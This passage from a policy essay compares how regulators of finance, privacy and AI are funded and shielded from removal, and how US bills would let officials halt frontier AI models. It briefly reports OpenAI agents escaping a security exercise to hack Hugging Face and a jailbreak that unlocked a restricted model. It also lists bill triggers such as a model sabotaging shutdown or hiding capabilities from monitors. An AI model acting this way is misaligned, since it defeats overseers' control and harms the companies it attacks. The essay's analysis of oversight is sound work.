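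Government lawyers told the courts that the Bureau would run out of money in early 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ signals CFPB funding may lapse in early 2026* (2025). A lawsuit over layoffs prevented this. The employees' union had sued in February 2025 to stop Vought from cutting the staff from about 1,700 to about 200, and an injunction issued that March was still in force. On 30 December Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled that "combined earnings" means everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses, and that Vought had violated the injunction by refusing to request money. Facing penalties for contempt of court, he requested $145 million on 9 January, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding*, and the Federal Reserve paid four days later.

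Two more federal judges have since rejected the Justice Department's reading. In September 2026, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon ruled for 22 states and the District of Columbia. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, she objected that the government had subtracted only interest rather than all expenses, and that its reading would make the Bureau's income depend on interest rates. She also held that Vought had violated the separation of powers by blocking money that Congress had authorized. She did not order a payment because the fiscal year was almost over.

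Vought complied with the Washington injunction while requesting as little money as he could. After the $145 million, he asked for $75.8 million and then $51.7 million. In *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (Vought, 2026), he told the Federal Reserve's chairman that he had chosen the last figure to satisfy the court and that the Bureau needed much less.

His time as acting director ended on 1 August 2026, and Mark Paoletta, the Bureau's chief legal officer, took over. Trump has nominated Brian Johnson as permanent director. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2026) reports that the court has paused the layoff case until 3 January 2027, or until 60 days after the Senate confirms Johnson, so that he can give his views. The staff had already shrunk from 1,758 in 2024 to 1,174 by March 2026. In September a House committee voted 28 to 21 to approve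 a bill that would fund the Bureau through yearly appropriations, according to Mondaq's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Proposed CFPB Reform Bill*.

### Did at-will removal defeat the funding?

The 2026 figures only partly support the conclusion that independent funding fails when the President can replace the person who has to request it. The Bureau could have drawn about $862 million under the old percentage, and Vought requested $272.5 million. Congress's lower cap accounts for about $395 million of the difference, or two-thirds, and his low requests account for the other $194 million. However, he would have requested nothing if the judge had let him.

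Removal protection would have helped keep the Bureau funded in 2025, because Chopra's five-year term ran until the autumn of 2026 and a protected director could have kept requesting money until then. It did not help in 2018, when the for-cause clause was still law, because the previous director had resigned and the President filled the vacancy with an official who already had another job in his administration. To protect an AI commission's income, a drafter would therefore also have to limit who can run it during a vacancy.

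Congress could get around a director who won't request money by having the Federal Reserve or the Treasury pay a fixed sum every October without a request, but the director could still decline to use it. In the year to June 2026 the Bureau brought one new public enforcement action and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. An AI regulator whose leader opposed halts would not order any, however well funded it was. Automatic funding would mainly help it keep paying its engineers until someone else took charge.

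### Executive Order 14215 and apportionment

Vought controlled the Bureau's spending by running the Bureau. To control other independent agencies, Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025. The order declares a policy of "presidential supervision and control of the entire executive branch" and exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

The White House rule review that the NRC now undergoes comes from this order and applies to other commissions too. The order also tells the budget office to check whether the commissions' spending fits the President's priorities and to adjust apportionments accordingly. The office may forbid spending on a particular activity if the law allows it. The order also bars government lawyers from taking a legal position that contradicts the President or the Attorney General.

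Suppose Congress gives an AI commission $200 million for a year, including $60 million to test models. The budget office could release the money for the commission's public registry at once and hold back the testing money until the last quarter. Federal law forbids officials to spend more than the budget office has released, so the commissioners could not start testing before then. If a dangerous model appeared in the spring, they would have no test results to justify a halt.

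The rule review would matter less for a halt, because it covers rules of general effect, such as one setting a capability threshold, and not an order to one company. The restriction on legal positions could affect the halt itself. If the Attorney General read "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean near-certain disaster, the commission's lawyers could not defend a broader reading in court.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the President's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. The GAO has found more than half a dozen violations since January 2025 but has not sued over any of them. Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for comptroller general?*, relaying Politico's reporting, adds that the Supreme Court has indicated that only the GAO may sue under the Act. Trump has nominated Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to lead the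 GAO for 15 years. Ueland told senators that he would not be a "stooge", according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

Congress can exempt an agency's funds from apportionment by statute, as it did for the CFPB. Such an exemption would prevent the budget office from restricting a commission's spending, but the commission's own leader could still restrict it.

### Other ways to pay a regulator

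| Source of money | Example | Who decides the amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets | Congress, every year | Congress can cut it, and the White House can slow its release |
| Fees that repay an appropriation | SEC, Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress, every year | The same, although industry bears the cost |
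| Fees the regulator sets | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks; UK Financial Conduct Authority | The regulator | It depends on the firms it oversees |
| Central bank transfer | CFPB | The director, up to a cap | The director can ask for nothing |
| Multi-year appropriation | Internal Revenue Service, 2022 | Congress, once | Congress can take it back |
| Endowment | None among major US regulators | Congress, once | It needs a very large sum at the start |

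Industry fees do not by themselves make a regulator independent. The SEC collects enough in fees to cover its budget, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The Comptroller and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority are freer because they set their own fees and need no yearly vote on their budgets.

Multi-year funding can outlast one hostile Congress, but not always. In 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion to spend over ten years, and by March 2025 later Congresses had taken back about half. An endowment would be harder to cut off because it pays out without further votes. At a 4 percent return after inflation, a commission spending $200 million a year would need a $5 billion endowment. Congress could still reclaim the capital with an ordinary law, and a larger unspent sum would be more tempting to take.

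### What a halt does to fee income

Fees seem a natural choice for AI because the developers are rich and their products create the risk, but there are very few developers to charge. Suppose the commission raises its $200 million budget by charging five developers in proportion to their revenue from frontier models, and the largest earns 40 percent of the total and so pays $80 million. If the commission halts all of that company's models for 90 days, the commission loses about $20 million, a tenth of its budget. If it halts all five developers for 90 days, it loses about $49 million, and after a year it has no income left, although it would probably need more testers than ever.

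Other ways of charging create different incentives.

| How the commission charges | Its income during a halt | What officials gain by doing |
|---|---|---|
| A share of current revenue | Falls | Lifting the halt early |
| A fee for each model approved | Falls | Approving models |
| An hourly rate for reviews, as for nuclear applicants | Rises while the review continues | Prolonging the halt |
| A fixed yearly charge based on earlier revenue | Stays the same that year | Neither |

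The fixed charge looks best because a company would owe it whether or not its models were running, much as the owner of an idle reactor still owes the yearly fee while it holds an operating license. But the United States has about 94 reactors, so losing one costs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission roughly 1 percent of its yearly reactor fees. Losing the largest AI developer would cost the AI commission 40 percent of its income. That developer could threaten to move its training abroad or refuse to pay while it challenged the halt in court.

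The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, depended on large clients in this way. A Senate investigation found in 2011 that Washington Mutual had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the Office's revenue from 2003 to 2008. Lenders could also choose their regulator to some extent, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office in 2007. The Office's examiners found serious problems at Washington Mutual year after year but did little to force changes, and the bank failed in September 2008. Congress abolished the Office in the same 2010 law that created the CFPB. Fees were probably only one reason for the Office's leniency, but an AI commission would rely far more on its largest payer than the Office did.

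A reserve equal to one year's spending would let a fee-funded commission halt every developer for a year without laying off staff. Congress would have to forbid the commission's leaders from using that reserve as a reason to collect less, as Vought did with the CFPB's savings.

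## European regulators whose independence is protected by law

The EU treaties have no equivalent of Article II of the US Constitution, which vests the executive power in one President. European legislators can therefore protect the independence of officials who issue orders and fines. They must do so for data protection authorities, which every EU country is required to have and which enforce privacy law against companies and the government itself. A 1995 directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence".

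Germany, whose state governments oversaw some of the authorities that checked private companies, argued that that phrase only required independence from those companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that it also required freedom from state influence, and the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in 2010. Two years later the court ruled against Austria, whose authority sat inside the Federal Chancellery and relied on civil servants who reported to a minister. Nobody alleged that a politician had interfered in either country, according to Verfassungsblog's *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective* (2014). The judges thought the risk of interference was enough, because it could lead officials into "prior compliance", or doing what a politician wants before being asked. Justice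 Sutherland had made much the same argument in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

### Hungary abolishes a supervisor's office

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection supervisor for a six-year term in September 2008. It could end his term early only by a two-thirds vote, and only for reasons such as a conflict of interest, a criminal conviction or not doing the job for more than 90 days.

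In 2011 Jóri ruled against the government over questionnaires it had sent citizens about the new constitution and social policy, which had barcodes that could link the answers to names. In June he ordered the agency responsible to destroy the data, and the agency took him to court. The new constitution came into force on 1 January 2012, and its transitional rules ended his term. A new authority, NAIH, took over his work. The President of Hungary appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead it for nine years, on the proposal of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. The Hungarian Government acknowledges in *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance* that the lawsuit ended after Jóri left, and Verfassungsblog reports that Péterfalvi never enforced Jóri's order.

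The timing suggests retaliation, but Orbán's government also reorganized the Supreme Court, the election commission and the media board in those years, so Jóri may have lost his post as part of a broader takeover of state institutions.

The Commission sued. Hungary replied that independence concerns how an authority works, not who runs it, that countries may choose the form of their regulators, and that the new authority was also independent. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Hungary could change the regulator's form, but held that it had to let the supervisor, Jóri, finish his term or remove him under the rules that already protected him. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one had inherited Jóri's open files. Hungary had ended his term through its constitution, but a country cannot use its constitution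 to excuse a breach of EU law.

Péterfalvi later defended the change in NAIH's *Annual report* (2015), writing that the old office had relied mainly on persuasion and mediation, while the new one had strong enforcement powers. He had a point, and the same issue matters for AI regulators. Governments will have good reasons to restructure these bodies as the technology changes, and each time they will have a chance to replace the members. The law could prevent this by moving sitting members into any successor body for the rest of their terms.

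### A ruling without a job

Jóri did not get his post back. The judgment of 8 April 2014 came more than 27 months after he left, when less than six months of his term remained.

The judges declared that Hungary had broken the law but did not specify a remedy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* read the ruling as implying that the removed official should return. Hungary had argued that this was impossible because it would have to dismiss Péterfalvi early, repeating the offense. The judges replied that this concerned compliance with the judgment, not whether the Commission could sue. They also refused Hungary's request to declare that the ruling did not affect Péterfalvi's term.

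According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Commission could have gone back to court for financial penalties if it thought Hungary had not complied. Verfassungsblog doubted there was a good remedy. It pointed to an earlier case that Hungary lost after forcing senior judges to retire early. Hungary then paid compensation to those who gave up their claims to their jobs. The Commission eventually accepted that as compliance, and the government kept the judges it had appointed in the meantime.

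Péterfalvi signed NAIH's report as president in March 2015, after Jóri's term would have ended, and signed its *Annual report 2024* (2025) four years after his first term was due to expire. Rimšēvičs, the Latvian central bank governor, did better because the European Central Bank's statute let him sue in the EU court himself. Jóri depended on the Commission to sue, and the case could produce only a finding against Hungary. A statute protecting AI regulators should therefore let a dismissed member sue directly and let the judges keep her in office while they decide.

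### An independent authority stops ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, gives members of a data protection authority terms of at least four years. A government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority can ban a company from using personal data.

Italy's authority used that power against a leading AI product. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, citing a data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, publicly called the order disproportionate, but the authority's four members did not back down. Parliament elects them for a single seven-year term. ChatGPT returned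 about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes.

The Italian action against OpenAI is probably the closest Europe has come to a halt order from a protected regulator. But OpenAI lost only one national market for a month and could keep training its models, so it had little reason to put heavy pressure on the Italian government.

### The AI Office and the people above it

The EU gave its AI regulator less independence. Under the AI Act of 2024, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask for access to its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is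 higher. The power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the EU market, so the Commission could not use it to stop a training run in California.

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department and has no separate legal existence. The Commission appoints its head as it appoints other senior officials, and the AI Act gives the post no fixed term. EU staff rules let the Commission transfer officials, or retire senior ones early, in the interest of the service. The head could contest either decision in the EU courts, but would have no list of permitted causes to rely on. The Commission funds the Office from its own budget, which the European Parliament and national governments approve each year. The AI Act has no supervision fee like the one the Commission charges the largest online platforms under another law.

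The Commission's members, who are mostly former national politicians, make the most important decisions. The treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and the European Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. These rules protect them fairly well from national governments, but not from the Commission's President, who can require any commissioner to resign.

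The AI Office can be criticised for not meeting the standard of independence that the Commission relied on in its case against Austria, because the Office's staff also report to a politician. The standard does not legally apply to the Office, since the AI Act never requires it to be completely independent, but the concern about prior compliance is the same. The Commission's digital department also funds European AI research and tries to help the industry grow. The US Congress ended a similar combination of regulation and promotion for nuclear power in 1974. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to make the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality, but it gave this up in negotiations with the national governments.

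The Commission can reply that the treaties already require it to be independent, and that it has enforced competition law against some of the world's largest companies for decades. During the 2025 trade dispute with the United States, its spokespeople repeatedly said that the EU's digital laws were not up for negotiation. An episode that September supports both sides. The Commission put off fining Google over its advertising business, and press reports said the trade commissioner had objected. Within days, it fined Google €2.95 billion. Pressure from inside the Commission seems to have helped Google very little. But a delay of a few days matters much more when a developer is about to release a dangerous model than when a regulator is punishing past conduct.

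EU law would probably allow a more independent design. Since 1958, judges have limited the powers that legislators may delegate to agencies. But in January 2014 they upheld the EU financial markets agency's power to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in an emergency, reasoning that the law set precise conditions and that courts could review each decision. An AI agency's power to halt frontier AI would have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge if its conditions were similarly precise.

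### Experts who can warn and national authorities

The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts is more independent than the AI Office but cannot decide anything. Its members must have no ties to AI developers, publish their interests and take no instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission may investigate after an alert but does not have to, and the Act does not require anyone to publish the alert. A duty to publish it and answer within a few weeks would make it much harder to ignore.

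The Commission chooses the panel's members and sought 60 of them for renewable two-year terms. In Jóri's case, Hungary argued that if fear of dismissal makes a regulator compliant, so does hope of another term, and EU law would then have to ban reappointment as well. The judges did not answer this argument. The risk is limited on the panel, since most experts have other careers and lose little if the Commission does not reappoint them. For full-time officials, Hungary's argument is a good reason to prefer a single long term, as Italy does.

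Article 70 of the AI Act requires the national authorities that supervise most other AI products to act "independently, impartially and without bias", a weaker standard than the one for privacy regulators.

| | Data protection authorities | AI Office | National AI authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Complete independence | None of its own | Independent, impartial and unbiased |
| Minimum term | Four years | None | None |
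| Dismissal | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | Commission can transfer or retire the head in the interest of the service | Left to national law |
| Money | Separate public budget | Part of the Commission's budget | "Adequate" resources, with a report to the Commission every two years |

The Act is stricter about certain high-risk AI systems that police, border agencies and courts use. A country must choose its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, to supervise them. Legislators evidently wanted regulators to be more independent when they supervise the government itself. A government that is counting on an AI company for jobs or military technology has a similar conflict of interest, but the stricter rule does not cover that case.

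### Britain's competition chair and its AI institute

In January 2025 the British government removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and polices monopolies, without formally dismissing him. He had held the post since 2022 and had well over two years of his term left. The statute lets a minister dismiss a member for incapacity or misbehavior, but ministers accused him of neither. They wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, said he had recognized that it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission. Because he stepped down, no court had to decide whether the government could lawfully have dismissed him for that reason.

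His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, had run Amazon's British business. That same month, the CMA had gained new powers over the largest technology companies and had just opened its first investigation under them, into Google. In March 2025 it closed its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, finding no grounds for a merger investigation. Nothing shows that the change of chair affected that decision, and the review had been running since 2023. But anyone at the CMA who was considering action against a large AI company had just seen ministers replace a chair they thought was not interested enough in growth.

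A for-cause clause does little to protect an official who agrees to resign. Drafters could require a minister who asks for a resignation to give Parliament written reasons, which would at least make the pressure public.

The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, was set up without a statute and has no legal protection for its independence. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes AI investment. The department employs its staff, funds its work and can change what it does by announcement. In February 2025 the minister renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute cannot order a company to stop anything, and developers let it test their models voluntarily. Being inside a ministry probably helped it to start quickly and work closely with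 the intelligence agencies. If Parliament gave it the power to halt a model, the minister responsible for AI investment would also control the people who decide whether to use that power.

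## Who can halt a frontier AI model in the United States in 2026

No American statute creates a power to halt AI models. But on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to force two frontier models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, off the market for nearly three weeks. He didn't need the agreement of a judge or a commission. By October, members of Congress had introduced three bills that directly address halts, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft. The two bills that describe a halt power in most detail would both give it to a cabinet secretary whom the President can dismiss at will.

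### Eighteen days in June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. In it, he told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version of the more capable Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. A company that cannot tell which customers are foreign can obey such an order only by shutting everyone out. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

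Lutnick acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government said a trusted partner had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public because of its skill at hacking. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the partner was Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the two sides did not disclose the risks they were working on.

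The law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal authority. The Act lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, and the department's rules also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick required a license from the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, for any foreigner to use either model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model. Customers who ask Fable a question receive an answer but not the model itself. In 2009 the bureau had advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export.

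The dispute ended before any court ruled on Lutnick's reading, and a lawsuit would have been hard. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what Congress allowed, but it cannot easily challenge the evidence behind it. Spencer Fane adds that there was no formal process and that the threat of criminal penalties compelled Anthropic to comply. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to settle quickly, since it had announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to go public.

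Its officials therefore went to Washington to negotiate (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick wrote to an Anthropic co-founder that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", which in export law means the risk of a product reaching the wrong users. Fable became available to the public again, while Mythos was restored only to vetted American organizations.

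Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That is hard to reconcile with Executive Order 14409, which rejects mandatory licensing. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the result a de facto licensing regime. It took no position on whether the Fable 5 order was wise, which depends on how serious the jailbreak was, but concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a law.

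The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked "the government picking the customers". Because Anthropic had shut down its models two weeks earlier, the government probably needed only to ask.

Anthropic was already suing the administration over a separate dispute. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation that officials generally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging retaliation. A California judge suspended the designation, while a D.C. Circuit panel declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk. No public evidence shows that the June order was a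 punishment, and the quick settlement counts against the idea. But the public had to rely on the word of a Secretary whom the President could fire at will. An official protected from removal and required to publish her reasons could have shown more convincingly that the order was about the jailbreak.

### The testers and the Federal Trade Commission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, is also in Lutnick's department, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It cannot order a company to stop anything. In June 2025, Lutnick announced that he was renaming it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it new priorities. A Secretary can make such changes by announcement again, including after an unwelcome test result.

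Congress could establish the center's role in statute. In early June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft that covered the center in part of its first title, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* shows. The FRONTIER Act, which they drew from that draft in July, does not mention the center. The bill would have the Secretary consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security instead, so the Secretary could let the center decline and still meet the bill's requirements for a halt.

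The FTC could act against an AI company that deceives its customers, but an executive order on state AI laws instead asked it to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's outputs. The commission missed its March 2026 deadline, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. Missing a deadline is not a refusal, and every commissioner by then was a Republican. But since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss a commissioner who refuses, and can therefore direct the regulator whose independence the Court protected in 1935 toward limiting what states may demand of AI companies.

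### Four proposals compared

The table compares the June order with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and Anthropic's draft, whose terms come from press reports. Where a proposal's terms on money or review are not public, the table gives the ordinary rule for federal departments and courts.

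| | Who decides | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | Secretary of Commerce | The President, at will | The department's yearly budget | Courts, mainly on constitutional claims or claims that he exceeded his powers |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The President, at will | The department's yearly budget; developers pay private verifiers | The Secretary after a hearing, then the district court in Washington |
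| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The President, at will | The department's yearly budget | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by banning and pausing; then the head of a new department | The President, at will | Yearly budget, unless the law provides otherwise | Federal courts, unless the law limits them |
| Anthropic's draft | A district judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department applies | Congress can impeach the judge; the President can dismiss the Secretary | Developers may pay the evaluators | An appeals court |

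No proposal relies on a commission. That may reflect *Slaughter*, since the Court would now probably strike down removal protection for any commissioner with the power to halt a model. But members of Congress had started to move away from independent regulators before *Slaughter*. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page plan for licensing advanced AI through an "independent oversight body", without explaining how its members could be removed. Their September 2025 bill would put the testing of advanced AI in the Department of Energy, whose Secretary has no removal protection.

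### A delay that ends a halt

The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would make it unusually easy to end a halt quietly, by letting an order lapse. After the Secretary issues a 45-day provisional order, the company has ten days to ask for a hearing. If it does, he then has 30 days to decide, and he can issue a final order only after that decision and while the provisional order is still in force. If the company asks on day 10 and he decides on day 40, he has five days to issue the final order. If he does not, the provisional order lapses, and he cannot issue another unless the facts have materially changed. The halt is just as hard to revive if he forgets to renew a final order before its 90 days run out.

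A President could rescue a company without dismissing anyone, by asking the Secretary to wait a week and let the provisional order lapse. The Secretary would then have seven days to tell four congressional committees that the order had lapsed and why, but the company could already be training again. Without the restriction on repeat orders, a Secretary could keep a company idle for months on preliminary findings, because no court can review a provisional order before the final one unless the company raises a constitutional claim. Congress could keep the restriction but allow one further provisional order when the last one lapsed through inaction.

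The FRONTIER Act would also let only the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an attempt by anyone else in the federal government, including the President, although a President who controlled the Secretary would control every such halt. Having a single decision-maker would protect companies from restrictions by several agencies at once, but a model would stay available if the Department of Homeland Security thought it was about to cause a disaster and the Commerce Secretary disagreed.

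The clause might not have stopped the June order. Lutnick referred to diversion in his letter of 30 June, and a future Secretary could cite that risk instead of a catastrophe. The company would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was a substantial part of the Secretary's real reason. A court may face the same kind of question about pretext if Trump dismisses Lisa Cook again.

Definitions would matter as much as motives. In June Anthropic argued that other public models had similar weaknesses. Under the FRONTIER Act a model's help with a cyberweapon counts toward catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument. But a separate exclusion for public information does not cover information from AI models of the same broad kind. A judge could read the two together to mean that a similar weakness in a rival's model is no defense. The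 Secretary would also have to apply any testing methods he had published before making a finding, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason to publish none.

Private verifiers are the bill's main check on the Secretary. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. He would not have to act on the warning. The verifiers' regular reports would become public within 30 days, with redactions, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the urgent warning. State attorneys general could sign up to receive it. Voters in most states elect their attorney general, so these are the only officials in the scheme with their own political base. They could not order a halt, but they could tell the public that the Secretary had ignored a warning,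 as far as confidentiality rules allowed.

The states could also sue developers that broke the bill's reporting and verification rules, for up to $1 million a day. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued the same developer over the same violations, the states could not start a case, and any case they had started would pause. An administration could therefore protect a company by filing its own lawsuit and pursuing it slowly.

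Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which they describe as a national framework based on risk (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. One likely source of that opposition is the override of state AI laws. The July bill keeps the override for safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose the power to make new rules on these subjects at the same time as enforcement passed to officials who answer to one President.

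### Shutting a model down after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a security exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lieu said he wanted to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In August he argued that Congress should pass the bill that year because AI models were already hacking companies without permission (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

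The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to cut off users and shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to use them once a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Most American bills set a higher bar, using figures of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The other kinds require no damage. They include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

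Incidents during structured testing do not count. OpenAI's agents escaped during an exercise, so a company in that position might claim the exception. The government would have a good answer, because the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A model still in training would probably fall outside the Kill Switch Act, since it applies to companies that already offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

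The President can dismiss the director of the cybersecurity agency, who would have to find that an incident occurred, for any reason, because the agency's statute doesn't restrict removal. Trump dismissed the first director, Christopher Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs publicly contradicted his claims of election fraud. The bill would add a halt power to the director's duties without adding any protection from removal. The Secretary would also have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, both of whom the President can dismiss just as freely.

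Orders under this bill have no end date, so delay would prolong a halt, the opposite of its effect under the FRONTIER Act. If the President replaced the Secretary, an order would remain until the new Secretary lifted it. That would help a justified halt survive a change of personnel, although the Secretary would have to report to Congress only when imposing an order and could lift it without telling anyone. An open-ended order would be harsh on a company that had done nothing wrong. The company would have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and a request not answered within five days would be denied. The company could then go to the D.C. Circuit, but would face penalties of up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed the order in the meantime.

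Many ordinary malfunctions could fit the phrase about unintended goals. This bill would be the most useful of the four to a President who wanted to punish a disfavored company. A President could also protect a favored company by relying on his Secretary never to declare an incident. The Secretary would have some say over which companies the law covers, because he would update the definition of a covered company by rule every year.

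### A ban that depends on a department

MeriTalk reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would start by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI, and would leave the rules to a new cabinet-level agency. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors want to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control, and would also direct the government to seek an international ban.

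A President could dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will even before *Slaughter*, so the ruling does not weaken this design. The pause would give the public some protection because it would not depend on an official having the courage to order it. The design is weakest when the pause ends, because a President who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with people who would write lenient rules. Development would then resume legally, even though the law was meant to restrain it.

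The permanent ban would also depend on whom the President appointed. The sponsors define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some researchers would say that the best models of 2026 already qualify, and others that none comes close. If the department's head decides, one Secretary could ban most frontier models and the next could ban none. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a criterion that would be even harder to apply in advance.

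Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support was unclear when Sanders announced it because the full text was not yet public. Axios saw the bill as a sign that Sanders believes there is an audience for much tougher AI policy, and noted that he and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon already oppose data centers together.

### Judges who must wait for someone to ask

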